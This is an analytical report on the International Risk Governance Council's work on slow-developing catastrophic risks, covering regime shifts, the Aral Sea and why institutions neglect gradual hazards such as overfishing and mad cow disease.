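# The International Risk Governance Council on slow-developing catastrophic risks, and how its principles fit gradual harms from AI

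## The International Risk Governance Council and its work on slow risks

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) was a Swiss foundation that advised governments and companies from 2003 to 2023 on risks too complex for any single authority to control. Between 2011 and 2018 it worked on what it called slow-developing catastrophic risks, which grow in ways that are hard to see at first but may end in the sudden transformation or collapse of a whole system. Its early examples came from biodiversity, finance and demographic change. A similar worry about artificial intelligence is that companies may gradually replace human workers, and people may hand over their decisions one at a time, without any single moment that calls for action. IRGC's ideas could help with such harms if the harms share the structure of the risks it studied.

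### The organisation

According to IRGC's own history, the public felt in the late 1990s, after several crises and a rise in natural disasters, that policymakers were losing control over risk. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), in *The International Risk Governance Council*, trace IRGC's founding to informal talks among business, government and academic leaders at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland. The Swiss State Secretariat for Education and Research, then under Charles Kleiber, set up IRGC in Geneva in 2003. Until 2012, the State Secretariat and the Swiss development agency funded it with companies such as the reinsurer Swiss Re, the power producers Électricité de France and E.ON, and the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The governments of Austria, the United States, China and South Korea contributed money or help in kind.

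After almost a decade, the State Secretariat reviewed IRGC's usefulness and proposed that a Swiss federal research institution take it in. In June 2012, IRGC's secretariat moved to the campus of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. EPFL became the main funder on 1 January 2013, according to IRGC's *Annual Report 2013* (2014), while Swiss Re, Oliver Wyman and others remained sponsors.

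The abbreviation IRGC later came to stand for two legally separate bodies that worked together. The International Risk Governance Council continued as a foundation, and EPFL opened an International Risk Governance Center. Most IRGC documents date the Center's opening to 2016, but IRGC's last home page dates it to 2015. The Center stopped work on 31 July 2023, as EPFL announced, and IRGC attributed this to its managing director's retirement. Morgan and colleagues add that IRGC had trouble finding new sponsors because it was both a university unit and a think tank with an international audience. The foundation has since closed too, and its assets went to the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss federal research institute, which keeps the publications available.

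IRGC brought experts together, summarised what they knew and gave advice that governments and companies were free to ignore. It did no research of its own, though the universities in its network did. It had access to senior officials and executives. In 2013 its board included a Chinese vice-minister of science, the head of reinsurance at Swiss Re and the United Nations' special representative for disaster risk reduction. Morgan and colleagues, who include several of IRGC's former leaders, concede that they could hardly measure its influence beyond anecdotes. Their best anecdote concerns Liu Yanhua, a board member and Chinese vice-minister who later applied IRGC's approach to climate risk as chair of China's expert committee on climate change. They also report that IRGC struggled to get invitations to advise at the national level, where officials write many of the regulations. Insiders have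 good reason to rate their own influence highly, so this admission carries some weight.

IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) uses "risk governance" broadly, to cover all the actors, rules, conventions and procedures that determine how people gather, analyse and communicate information about a risk and then decide what to do. The term also applies to risks that no one can manage the way a factory director manages the risk of a boiler explosion. Decisions that affect the depletion of ocean fisheries, for example, lie with many states, companies and crews, and IRGC calls whatever arrangement those parties have among themselves governance.

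Ortwin Renn, a sociologist at the University of Stuttgart, led the work on IRGC's general framework, which IRGC published as a white paper in 2005. The framework is a generic method for assessing, managing and communicating risks that agencies can adapt to their own fields. It combines technical estimates of harm with a study of people's values, motivations and preferences, because a risk policy can fail by getting either wrong. IRGC based nearly all its later work on the framework, including its work on slow risks, for which it thought conventional ways of reducing risk were inadequate.

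### From Venice to the guidelines of 2018

The work on slow risks began with a workshop that IRGC held in Venice on 24–26 August 2011 with the Istituto Veneto di Scienze, Lettere ed Arti, a learned academy. A small group of scientists and policymakers discussed how to avoid the consequences of risks that develop so slowly that they are often "invisible", as IRGC put it. Len Fisher, a physicist at the University of Bristol who published a book on the warning signs of collapse that year, attended and later wrote up the results.

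The Venice meeting almost certainly took place in August 2011, although Fisher's memoir *Global challenges* (2018) places it in 2012. IRGC's project page, *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences*, gives the exact days in August 2011, and Fisher was already speaking on the subject for IRGC at a conference in Zürich in June 2012.

Fisher's concept note, *Preparing for Future Catastrophes*, appeared in January 2013. According to IRGC's summary, Fisher argued that slow-developing catastrophic risks are inevitable because the potential for them lies in the structure of complex societies, as it does in ecosystems. Fisher also considered whether anyone can predict these risks early enough to act, and concluded that the best defence, and often the only one, is to build social and economic structures that can adapt quickly to sudden change.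 This is awkward for a finance ministry, which would have to pay for general robustness without a specific threat to justify the expense.

On 27 and 28 June 2013, IRGC gathered 20 people at Swiss Re's conference centre in Rüschlikon, near Zürich, with Fisher's note as the starting point. It asked them how to improve policies for slow-developing risks that can cause sudden shifts or even systemic collapse, and how to improve mutual understanding between scientists and policymakers. Under these two questions it listed harder ones: how policy can rest on evidence when the science gives no definite answer, whether any solutions are both realistic and fair, and what incentives and constraints each community works under. IRGC's annual report describes the participants as coming from academia and industry and mentions no policymakers, which is strange for a meeting that was partly about them. The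 group left two questions for further research: which quantitative models can represent how such risks develop, and which institutions can work well with scientific models while staying flexible.

Anjali Nursimulu then wrote the longer treatment, *Governance of Slow-developing Catastrophic Risks* (2015), which combines the findings of the two workshops with a review of the scientific literature and real cases. Its three parts cover the evaluation, management and governance of these risks.

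After 2015, IRGC treated slow risks as part of a larger subject, systemic risk, which is the risk that a whole system, rather than one part, breaks down through spreading failures. IRGC prepared guidelines on systemic risk through two workshops in 2017, and more than 40 experts took part in the process. Marie-Valentine Florin, IRGC's managing director, wrote the text with Nursimulu and Benjamin Trump, and the Center at EPFL published it in 2018. Its preface lists the slow-risk project as one of four sources, alongside the general framework and IRGC's work on emerging risks and on resilience. Nursimulu's work on both texts provided continuity, but the focus had changed. Fisher had ended with an outline for governments and had used examples from finance. The 2018 guidelines address organisations of any kind, public or private, and IRGC excluded purely financial risks from them.

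Slow risks were always a small part of IRGC's work. Morgan and colleagues chose six examples of its contributions, on topics such as small nuclear reactors, self-driving cars and systemic risk, but devoted none to slow-developing risks. Their list of publications includes the 2015 report under slow-developing risks but omits Fisher's note.

### The ball in the cup

All of these documents rely on a few ideas from ecology and the study of complex systems. A *complex adaptive system*, such as an economy, a city or an ecosystem, consists of many parts that respond to one another and to their surroundings, so nobody can work out how the whole will behave by studying the parts separately. IRGC illustrates this with the British Academy's answer to Queen Elizabeth II, who had asked why nobody foresaw the financial crisis of 2008. The Academy replied that everyone had seemed to be doing their own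 job properly, and that each separate risk may rightly have looked small even though the risk to the system was vast.

The parts of such a system influence one another in loops. *Damping feedback* counteracts a change. When a fish stock shrinks a little, for example, the survivors find more food, breed faster and restore the numbers. *Amplifying feedback* enlarges a change, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal frightens other depositors into withdrawing too. Scientists call damping feedback negative and amplifying feedback positive, without implying that either is better. As long as damping feedback prevails, the system keeps returning to roughly the same condition. This self-sustaining condition is called a regime. A *regime shift* is a change of the whole system from one regime to another. Some regime shifts are welcome, and the 2018 guidelines include advice on how to bring them about.

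IRGC explains regime shifts with a picture from the ecologist Marten Scheffer, in which a ball lies at the bottom of one of two cups separated by a ridge. The ball's position represents the system's present state, and each cup represents a regime. If something nudges the ball, the cup's sloping sides bring it back, which represents damping feedback. At the top of the ridge, the feedback becomes amplifying, and the slightest further push sends the ball down into the other cup.

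A shock can throw the ball over the ridge, but the ball can also change cups without a shock if the surface changes shape. A *slow variable* is a condition that changes gradually and determines that shape, such as the amount of debt in a financial system or the amount of water farmers take from a river. As it drifts, the cup becomes shallower, but the ball stays near the bottom, so an observer who watches only the ball sees almost nothing happen. At the *tipping point*, the cup disappears and the ball rolls into the other one. The two causes often work together, since a small shock can push the ball out of a shallow cup. People then tend to blame the shock, though the same shock would have done little harm twenty years earlier, when the cup was deeper.

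Undoing a regime shift takes a larger reversal of pressure than preventing it would have taken, a property called *hysteresis*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first cup disappears when pressure on the system rises to 10, and the second disappears only when pressure falls to 4. Between 4 and 10 both cups exist, and the ball stays in whichever one it already occupies. A government that acts at 9 can keep the system in its old state with a modest effort. If it waits until pressure reaches 10 and then brings it back to 9, the ball stays in the second cup. To return the ball to the first cup, the government has to bring pressure down to 4. In the extreme case, no reversal of pressure is large enough to restore the old state.

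IRGC's example is the Aral Sea in Central Asia, once one of the four largest lakes in the world. From the 1960s, irrigation projects diverted its two main rivers to cotton and wheat fields. By 2007 the lake had shrunk to a tenth of its original size, and by 2014 its eastern basin was dry. IRGC concludes that the ecosystem had crossed a threshold and could not return to its original state even after the cause was removed. The case is weaker evidence for this than IRGC's wording suggests, because IRGC gives no figures for the rivers' flow after the diversion supposedly ended. The lake can demonstrate hysteresis, the failure to recover once a pressure is removed, only if the pressure on it actually fell.

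Fisher also compares sudden collapse to the physicist Per Bak's sandpile. Someone drops grains onto a pile one at a time until one sets off a slide, which may be a trickle down one side or an avalanche that takes the whole pile. Fisher points out that banks had failed before 2008 with only local damage, but then the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers set off a global collapse. In the sandpile, there seems to be no way to know the size of the slide before the last grain falls. The cup offers more hope of a warning, because a ball in a shallow cup rolls back more slowly after a nudge, and an observer can in principle measure that. Fisher finds that the sandpile does not show what happens inside a collapsing system, and therefore turns to network science, which treats the system as a web whose connections keep changing.

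Fisher goes further and holds that every complex adaptive network can shift suddenly to a new state. In its account of the June 2013 workshop, IRGC more carefully says that whether such transitions exist depends on the system's nonlinearities, where effects grow out of proportion to their causes. IRGC's version is better because some systems have no tipping point. In the ball-and-cup model, a surface can have a single cup that moves as pressure builds. The ball moves with it and returns at the same pace when the pressure eases. Damage in such a system may be severe and may go unnoticed for decades, but the system has no tipping point. Anyone who claims that an economy or a society is close to one therefore has to show where the amplifying feedback comes from.

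## What counts as a slow-developing catastrophic risk

In the abstract of the 2015 report, Nursimulu defines slow-developing catastrophic risks as risks whose growth is "hardly discernible at first or by non-experts" but may lead to a critical transition, also called a regime shift. These risks can therefore have catastrophic consequences, which Nursimulu measures in deaths or economic losses.

The words "or by non-experts" greatly widen the definition, because a danger that every specialist can see still qualifies if ministers and voters cannot see it. The word "may" widens it further, since nobody has to prove that a tipping point exists before a risk can count. But the losses must result from the transition, so a harm that kills people every year without causing one falls outside the definition, however many it kills. The definition also excludes losses other than death or money, so a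 nation could lose its language or political freedom without a catastrophe in this sense. That exclusion will matter for the erosion of human agency by AI.

At the 2011 Venice workshop, IRGC originally used "catastrophe" for any tipping point, regime shift or collapse, whether good or bad. Mathematicians use the word in much the same way, for a sudden jump in a system whose conditions change smoothly. Under the Venice definition, the fall of a dictatorship can be a catastrophe, and so can a pond's change from murky to clear. The 2015 definition would include these events only if many people died or a lot of money was lost as a result.

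Under the neutral definition, scientists can establish that a regime shift has happened without agreeing on whose losses count. Under the 2015 definition they have to decide whose losses count, because a shift that ruins some people often enriches others. IRGC recognised this in 2018, when it advised organisations to support the losers of a transition. The 2015 definition is still better for policy, because a government needs to know which changes to prevent and the neutral definition doesn't identify them. But a claim that is true of catastrophes in the neutral sense may be false of catastrophes in the 2015 sense, and IRGC's claim that catastrophes are inevitable has this problem.

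### Neighbouring kinds of risk

A table in IRGC's 2018 guidelines compares conventional, emerging and systemic risks but has no row for slow-developing risks. The version below adds that row and one for global catastrophic risks, a class that other researchers use.

| Class | What sets it apart | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | People know the risk well, and standard ways of managing it work | Bicycle theft, salmonella, car accidents, obesity |
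| Emerging | The risk is new, or a known risk appears in new conditions, so its causes and probability are uncertain | Products of synthetic biology, malaria at higher latitudes |
| Systemic | Single failures spread through a connected system by contagion | The 2008 financial crisis, the Aral Sea, pandemics, climate change |
| Slow-developing catastrophic | Growth is hard to see and may end in a regime shift with heavy losses | Loss of biodiversity, build-up of financial instability |
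| Global catastrophic | The harm reaches a certain size, whatever its cause or speed | Climate change, pandemics, great-power war, asteroid impact |

One risk can belong to several classes. IRGC notes that people may first see a systemic risk as an emerging one, and climate change fits three of the rows. Slow-developing and systemic risks are the hardest to tell apart. They are not the same, since a pandemic is systemic but can cross the world in weeks. IRGC's definition of systemic risk emphasizes contagion, so it does not fit all of IRGC's own examples. The Aral Sea, for instance, lost its water as a whole, not through a failure that spread from one part to the rest.

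*Resilience* (2026) instead uses "systemic risk" for a shock big enough to affect an entire system, such as an earthquake, and contrasts this with systems that create the conditions for their own failure. By that definition, most slow-developing risks would not be systemic. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theory of global crises that offers a better distinction. The theory separates the "long fuse big bang", in which stress builds up for years before a sudden change, from the "ramifying cascade", in which a failure spreads from part to part. IRGC's slow-developing risks are of the first kind, though some set off a cascade at the end, as mortgage debt did in 2008.

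The web page *Risk Science* reproduces a policy framework that builds on IRGC's and probably comes from Fisher's 2013 note. The framework describes slow-developing catastrophic risks as "manufactured" in political terms, because they are someone's fault or someone should have predicted them. This would exclude a slow natural process such as pressure building under a volcano, which the 2015 definition does not exclude.

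Whether a risk counts as globally catastrophic depends only on the size of the harm. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, set the threshold at consequences likely to harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of US dollars. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) use the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough benchmark, or about 800 million people today. The 2008 financial crisis meets the first threshold but falls far short of the second. Anders Sandberg is an author of both papers, and their different thresholds show that the field has not settled on a number. The IRGC set no threshold for slow-developing risks, and a disaster that ruins a single region can qualify.

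### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea was such a regional disaster. IRGC also used it as an example of an irreversible regime shift, but the evidence does not support that use.

The Aral Sea has no outlet, so its size depends on how much water comes in and how much evaporates. According to *The Aral Sea* (Micklin, Aladin and colleagues, 2020), the Amu Darya and Syr Darya rivers brought in 56 cubic kilometres of water a year between 1911 and 1960, rain and snow added 9, and 66 evaporated. The lake's level varied by less than a metre in those decades.

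Farmers had irrigated the basin for some three thousand years. Until the 1960s this did not greatly reduce the flow into the lake, because much of the water ran back from the fields into the rivers and drier riverbanks and deltas lost less water to plants and evaporation. These effects could no longer compensate as the irrigated area grew from about 5 million hectares in 1960 to 8.2 million in 2010.

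| Year | Area (km²) | Volume (km³) | Average salinity (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67,499 | 1,089 | 10 |
| 1971 | 60,200 | 925 | 12 |
| 1976 | 55,700 | 763 | 14 |
| 1989 | 39,734 | 364 | 30 |
| 2018 | 9,668 | 79 | 7 in the north, over 150 in the west |

The Aral Sea's salinity rose slowly at first, by only 1.5 grams per litre between 1961 and 1970. But Micklin and colleagues report that fishery experts knew by the 1950s that the irrigation plans would make the lake saltier and destroy its fishery. Soviet biologists tried to prepare by introducing species that tolerate salt, but did it carelessly. Baltic herring, introduced in 1954–1956, ate so much of the plankton that they later starved in large numbers. Because the problem was not hard for experts to discern, the Aral Sea meets the first part of the definition only through the words "or by non-experts".

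Whether the lake passed a tipping point depends on whether one looks at its water or its animals. The water has a strong damping feedback because a smaller surface evaporates less. From 1911 to 1960, evaporation exceeded rainfall by about 0.85 metres a year. At that rate, the average inflow from 1992 to 2011, 8.8 cubic kilometres a year, would sustain a lake of roughly 10,000 square kilometres. The lakes that remained in 2018 covered 9,668 square kilometres. This rough estimate ignores the lake's division into separate basins and the effect of salt on evaporation, but it suggests that the lake shrank about as far as the reduced inflow required and then more or less stopped, which can be explained without a tipping point.

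The animals disappeared in steps. Most freshwater invertebrates died out between 1971 and 1976, as salinity passed 12 to 13 grams per litre. After several fairly stable years, another wave of losses began in 1987 at about 27 grams, and a further one hit the southern part in the mid-1990s at around 50. Fish stopped reproducing in the mid-1970s, when salinity passed 14 grams, and the fishery was gone by 1981. These are real thresholds in what species can tolerate, but they do not amount to hysteresis, because the fish returned after salinity fell.

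The Aral Sea had split in two in the late 1980s, and between 2003 and 2005 the government of Kazakhstan and the World Bank built a 13-kilometre dike and dam to keep the Syr Darya's water in the northern part. The dam and related works on the river cost 86 million dollars. Salinity there fell below 10 grams per litre, native fish returned from the rivers where they had survived, and the yearly catch rose from 695 tonnes in 2005 to 6,000 in 2016. The recovery has not been steady. UZ24's *Shimoliy Orolga suv qaytmoqda* (2026), an Uzbek news report, puts the northern lake at 23.4 cubic kilometres in August 2026, up from 18.9 in 2022 but below the 28.8 that Micklin and colleagues estimated for 2018.

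IRGC called the change in the Aral Sea irreversible on the assumption that people had eliminated its cause, but they never did. The average inflow of 8.8 cubic kilometres a year was 16 per cent of what a full recovery needs, and National Geographic's *Can the Aral Sea be reborn?*, from May 2026, still names cotton irrigation as the main reason so little water arrives. Micklin and colleagues calculate that if the rivers again delivered 56 cubic kilometres a year, the lake would reach 60,000 square kilometres in 45 years, though a full return would take more than a century. The lake has recovered from a deep decline before. Some time between the 11th and 16th centuries, its level fell by more than 20 metres, very likely because people had diverted the Amu Darya towards the Caspian Sea. Hunters later found a medieval Islamic tomb on ground that had been 19 metres under water in the early 1960s.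 The river eventually returned to the Aral Sea, and the lake had recovered by the mid-1600s.

The economy around the lake makes a better case for a regime shift, and IRGC's word "irreversible" describes the politics of irrigation much better than the ecosystem. Cotton employs a quarter of Uzbekistan's workforce, according to National Geographic, so Micklin and colleagues consider a large cut in irrigation improbable. Irrigation created farms and jobs, which then created demand for more irrigation. This amplifying feedback may explain why the lake stays small although it could physically refill.

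Tens of thousands of people lost their work in fishing and related trades, and salty dust from the dry lake bed damaged crops and lungs. The loss of water and fish caused these harms, which would have been just as bad in a lake with no tipping point.

### Harm without a threshold

IRGC classed obesity, like bicycle theft, as a conventional risk, meaning one with recognisable patterns and stable methods of management that work if people apply them properly. That description fits obesity poorly. Obesity spread for decades in most countries despite public-health campaigns and food regulation, and it now affects more than a billion people. It grows slowly, no single year looks alarming, and its toll in lives and money is far above Fisher and Sandberg's threshold. But we lack evidence of a regime shift, a national level of obesity beyond which the increase continues by itself. The 2015 definition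 therefore also excludes obesity, though for a different reason.

Leaded petrol is a cleaner test. Companies sold it for cars from 1923 until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop. Lead damages children's brains at doses too low for parents to notice, and doctors know of no safe level, so every increase in traffic did more harm. When governments banned leaded petrol, the lead in children's blood fell. The harm was slow, nearly invisible and enormous, but it didn't involve any system passing a tipping point.

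A smooth decline can even end in the same place as a collapse. *Predicting catastrophic shifts* (2015) contrasts populations that vanish suddenly under growing stress with others that dwindle to extinction without any jump. Two small models show how this works. Let *x* be a population as a share of the most its habitat could hold, *b* its birth rate and *d* its death rate. If each animal can breed without looking for a partner and only crowding holds the numbers down, the population changes at the rate

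*bx*(1 − *x*) − *dx*

and settles at *x* = 1 − *d*/*b*. Set *d* to 1 and let a worsening environment push *b* down from 5 to 2. The population shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5, and it reaches zero, with no jump, when *b* reaches 1.

Now suppose that the animals have to find one another to breed. Births then depend on *x* squared, the rate of change becomes

*bx*²(1 − *x*) − *dx*

and the population settles at *x* = (1 + √(1 − 4*d*/*b*))/2. As *b* falls from 5 to 4, the population shrinks from 0.72 to 0.5. Just below 4 the equation has no solution above zero, and the remaining half dies out. Raising *b* to 5 again does not help once only a few animals are left, because they rarely meet.

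IRGC's definition covers the population of animals that need partners but not the population of animals that don't, although both go extinct. It excludes the second because that decline has no tipping point. Without a tipping point, a government that acts late still gets results in proportion to its effort, and it needs no special theory to know this. A definition that included every gradual harm would also cover minor problems such as potholes.

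But deaths from a gradual harm can't be reversed when the pressure eases, and the features that make a slow risk hard to see are unrelated to whether it ends in a sudden change. It is also rarely possible to know in advance whether a threshold exists. The word "may" in the definition softens the exclusion, because it admits any harm that could plausibly have a tipping point. The definition is right to treat thresholds as a separate reason for acting early, but as a test of which slow harms deserve a government's attention, it excludes too much, as leaded petrol shows. Governments should choose which harms to address by their severity and slowness, then ask whether each one has a tipping point.

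### From possible to inevitable

In 2018, Fisher gave a fuller argument for inevitability. Societies and economies are complex adaptive networks, and all such networks can suddenly shift to a different state, so collapse is "always on the cards".

The premise that societies are complex adaptive networks is mostly sound. Fisher and Sandberg list five marks of such a network: its parts are connected, they organise themselves, nobody controls them from one centre, small changes can have large effects, and the whole behaves in ways that its parts do not explain. Economies have all five. But when they apply the list to particular threats, they leave some entries blank. For genocidal totalitarianism they fill in only the connections, and put a question mark under the behaviour of the whole. That makes sense, since a dictator controls things from one centre.

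The premise that all such networks can tip is weaker, and IRGC's own account of its 2013 workshop already qualified it. Fisher appeals to the mathematics of the ecologist Robert May, who asked in 1972 whether large networks tend to be stable. In May's model, each of *S* species affects a share *C* of the others at random, with typical strength *s*, and damps its own fluctuations with strength 1. The network is almost certainly stable if *s*√(*SC*) is below 1 and almost certainly unstable if it is above. With *s* at 0.1 and *C* at one half, 100 species give 0.7 and 400 give 1.4, so adding species alone can destabilise the network. But this result concerns random networks, and real ones are not random. Fisher concedes that evolution has weeded out the unstable ones among living organisms. Laws and central banks may do some of this for economies. May's result also concerns only whether a network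 recovers from a small nudge, not whether it has another regime to fall into.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The step from "this can happen" to "this will happen" requires the yearly chance to stay above some minimum for long enough. A transition with a 1 per cent chance every year has a 63 per cent chance of happening within a century and more than 99 per cent within five centuries. But if people make the system a little safer, so that the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, the chance that the transition ever happens is about 18 per cent. Fisher would need to show that no such improvement is possible, and the historical cases do not show this. Fisher cites Rome, whose population fell by three quarters in five decades, but nobody has counted the societies that came under similar strain and withstood it.

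The two meanings of "catastrophe" also weaken the argument that catastrophes are inevitable. If the word covers any regime shift, good or bad, societies will almost certainly go through more of them, but that alone is no reason for surprise or worry. If it means a shift with great losses, the argument doesn't show that one is inevitable, because network theory doesn't predict how many people a transition will hurt. That depends partly on how well they have prepared, which is why Fisher advises building resilience. IRGC itself never acted on the strong version of the argument. By 2018 it called collapses "largely inevitable", and the same guidelines list preventing undesirable regime shifts among their aims.

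### The sandpile

Per Bak's sandpile model makes inevitability easier to believe, because large collapses are bound to happen in it. In its standard form, grains land on random squares of a grid. A square that reaches four grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours. Any neighbour that already had three then topples too, and so on, while grains that go over the edge disappear. Without outside adjustment, the pile reaches a state in which the next grain may move nothing or may start a slide across most of the grid. Physicists call this self-organised criticality. Large slides are far less common than small ones, but they need no special cause.

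Fisher admits that the model is an idealisation and may not even describe real heaps, such as the waste tips of coal mines. It has bigger problems as a model of society. A square always topples at four grains, but after a banking crisis regulators can raise the threshold by making banks hold more capital. People can also intervene as ski resorts do, by setting off small avalanches to prevent large ones. The model does not depict a regime shift, because the pile has only one regime and no hysteresis. Even after the biggest slide, new grains build it up to the same condition as before. In power grids and banks, as in the model, the size of a failure may have little to do with the size of its trigger.

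The 2018 guidelines call collapses "often foreseeable", while Fisher says they can come with little or no warning. The sandpile shows how both can be true. Someone who watches the pile knows that slides will come, but not when or how large they will be. Geologists face the same uncertainty with an earthquake fault. IRGC's 2013 workshop likewise found that the difficulty lies in the timing and impact of a shift. Fisher and Sandberg add that random variation inside a system can tip it with no warning, whereas other shifts often follow a measurable slowdown in recovery. Even then, people may not be able to use the signal in time.

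Some disagreement remains, because Fisher also writes that a network may flip with "no identifiable cause", and nobody can foresee a collapse whose cause they cannot identify even afterwards. Neither Fisher nor IRGC counts how often this happens. The Aral Sea's decline, however, was clearly foreseeable. The experts of the 1950s correctly predicted its cause, direction and main victim about a decade before the lake began to shrink, but the irrigation went ahead.

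## Why institutions neglect gradual hazards

The Soviet government went ahead with irrigation despite its own experts' warnings, so ignorance does not explain its decision. IRGC tried twice to explain this kind of neglect. Between 2008 and 2010 it catalogued the ways organisations mishandle risks, and its 2018 guidelines gave a shorter list of reasons why people underestimate systemic risks. The catalogue helps an organisation find its weak spots, but the list comes closer to an explanation because each reason describes a mechanism that may or may not be at work in a given case.

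### The catalogue of deficits

IRGC (2008) listed common deficits in risk governance, and IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009) explains them with cases. A deficit is either a deficiency, where the process lacks some element, or a failure, where people do not act or act unsuccessfully. IRGC found 23 deficits, ten in assessing risks and thirteen in managing them.

| Cluster | Group | Deficits |
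|---|---|---|
| Assessing | Gathering knowledge | Missed early warnings; missing facts; ignorance of how the public sees the risk |
| Assessing | Disputed knowledge | No say for the people affected; poor judgement of which risks are acceptable; biased or incomplete information |
| Assessing | Complex systems | Poor grasp of how the parts interact; blindness to fast or fundamental change; too much or too little trust in models |
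| Assessing | Limits of knowledge | Failure to imagine surprises |
| Managing | Designing policy | No effective strategy; too few options; wasteful or unfair policies; unforeseen side effects; time horizons shorter than the risk; poor balance of openness and secrecy |
| Managing | Responding | Too weak or too strong a response to warnings; poor handling of shared resources; unresolved conflicts; rigidity in the face of the unexpected |
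| Managing | Organisation | Weak enforcement; too little capacity; scattered responsibilities |

Britain's response to mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle that people can catch from infected beef, showed several deficits at once. In 1979 a royal commission recommended minimum standards for the plants that turned carcasses into animal feed, but the incoming Thatcher government withdrew the proposed rules. The disease was first diagnosed in cattle in 1986. Officials kept assuring the public that British beef was safe, even after a cat developed a similar disease in 1990. The health department and the agriculture ministry barely worked together, and enforcement of a ban on putting risky offal into human food was lax. By September 2009, 165 people had died of the human form. IRGC suspects an "unwillingness to know", partly because the knowledge would have hurt the beef industry.

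IRGC meant the catalogue as a checklist, and it works well as one, but it explains neglect less well. A failure to respond to early warnings is just another name for neglect. The catalogue also counts both over-reaction and under-reaction to a warning as deficits, so almost any bad outcome fits somewhere in it. IRGC did not rank the deficits, and *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010), its shorter guide for practitioners, leaves each organisation to decide which matter most to it.

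### Six mechanisms

The 2018 guidelines describe four mechanisms, mostly from the work of Ortwin Renn, and IRGC's other papers add two.

IRGC argues that people expect a cause to lie close to its effects in time and space, so they overlook small changes that do their damage decades later or far away. Asbestos, for example, can cause lung disease up to 50 years after exposure. According to IRGC, this delay helped make industry and regulators complacent, and claims from victims in Britain alone could reach £20 billion. But even an employer who understood the delay would have been tempted to do nothing, because later managers would face the claims. Neglect can also continue after people learn what causes the harm, which suggests that mistaken intuitions are not the main problem. Officials in New Orleans knew that a hurricane could break the levees, and even had a name for it, "the New Orleans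 scenario", but they did too little before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005.

Large systems also often have many bodies in charge of their parts but none with the legitimacy to act on the whole. The British Academy's letter to the Queen about the financial crisis, which the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy signed in July 2009, describes connected imbalances over which "no single authority had jurisdiction". But Besley and Hennessy mainly blamed a failure of collective imagination. Even an authority with power over the entire financial system would have had to imagine the crisis before it could act to prevent it. If scattered responsibility is the main obstacle, institutions should manage hazards that fall under a single authority much better than others.

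According to the policy framework that calls slow risks "manufactured", many of these risks cross borders, so it is unclear who owns them and who should deal with them. A ministry that acknowledges a manufactured risk may also have to admit that it let the risk grow, which gives it a reason not to investigate. IRGC's phrase "unwillingness to know" describes this reluctance well, and it can occur even when it is clear who owns the risk.

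The third mechanism follows from the ball-and-cup model. People learn by trial and error, but in a system with a tipping point, a mistake can bring rewards for years while the cup grows shallower. IRGC notes that many of the American mortgage products behind the 2008 crisis were so new that they had never been through a recession or a fall in house prices. Every year of rising prices seemed to confirm that they were safe. This mechanism applies only where there is a threshold. Where harm grows in step with its cause, as with leaded petrol, the bad results come early, and people can learn from them if someone measures them.

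Institutions can sometimes learn from a crisis after the tipping point has passed, although IRGC says that such learning is either impossible or too costly. *Fisheries Depletion and Collapse*, a case study by Hauge, Cleeland and Wilson for IRGC's catalogue, describes how North Sea herring collapsed in 1975–76 after regulators had failed to act on years of warnings, including catches in which four out of five fish were juveniles. When the stock again became dangerously low in 1995, the authorities acted quickly, and the European Union and Norway agreed on how to manage it in 1997. By 2003 the herring had recovered without even a temporary closure of the fishery. Memory of the first collapse helped win the industry's support.

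Hauge and colleagues think it may have mattered more that only a few well-funded companies fished for herring, which weakened the fourth mechanism, free riding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can give up 10,000 euros of catch this year and thereby leave enough fish to earn the whole fleet 30,000 euros later. If 100 equal companies share the fishery, the one that holds back gets only 300 euros. It does better to keep fishing and hope the others hold back, although all would gain if everyone did. If only two companies share the fishery, each gets 15,000 euros from its own restraint, so holding back pays even if the other doesn't. Free riding should therefore be worst where many parties share a hazard, and it should disappear where one party bears all the costs and gets all the benefits. IRGC concludes that policymakers should change the incentives rather than rely on changing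 human nature.

The fifth mechanism is attention. IRGC warned in its first list that organisations concentrate on high-profile risks and neglect others that are more probable but less prominent. A recent disaster makes a risk prominent, but a gradual hazard may produce no disaster until it is too late. People also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) calls the Lucretius problem. Organisations did prepare thoroughly for the "Millennium Bug", the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, without any earlier disaster of that kind to prompt them, but they had a known date to prepare for, which most gradual hazards lack.

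Finally, experts usually study one part of a system, so they can miss how the parts affect each other. IRGC's *Emerging risks* (2010) contrasts this "silo mentality" with systems thinking. In the Barents Sea, north of Norway, scientists who assessed the capelin, a small fish, had rarely studied its relation to herring, which had been scarce since the late 1960s. In 1983 an inflow of Atlantic water produced an exceptionally large number of young herring, which ate the young capelin while cod ate many of the older ones. Fishing added to these losses, and the capelin population collapsed. Researchers then examined the stomach contents of many fish to learn which species ate which, and managers now receive a warning when herring larvae are abundant.

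Silos explain why officials lack knowledge, but officials also ignore knowledge they have. In 1985, scientists recommended that nobody fish for capelin the following year, but the Soviet-Norwegian commission in charge set a quota for political reasons. The boats could not find enough fish to fill it.

### The northern cod

The northern cod off Newfoundland, Canada, once supported one of the world's greatest fisheries. Hauge and colleagues describe how industrial overfishing destroyed it between the late 1960s and the late 1980s, even though the government was using a mathematical model to set catch limits.

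Later reassessments found that scientists had overestimated the stock by as much as 100 per cent. With an error of that size, a quota meant to take a fifth of the fish takes two fifths. The model treated several populations with different spawning grounds as one. It assumed that a constant share of the fish died of natural causes each year, but predators and poor conditions may have killed a larger share shortly before the collapse. Crews also threw undersized fish overboard, so the catch records understated how many fish the industry killed.

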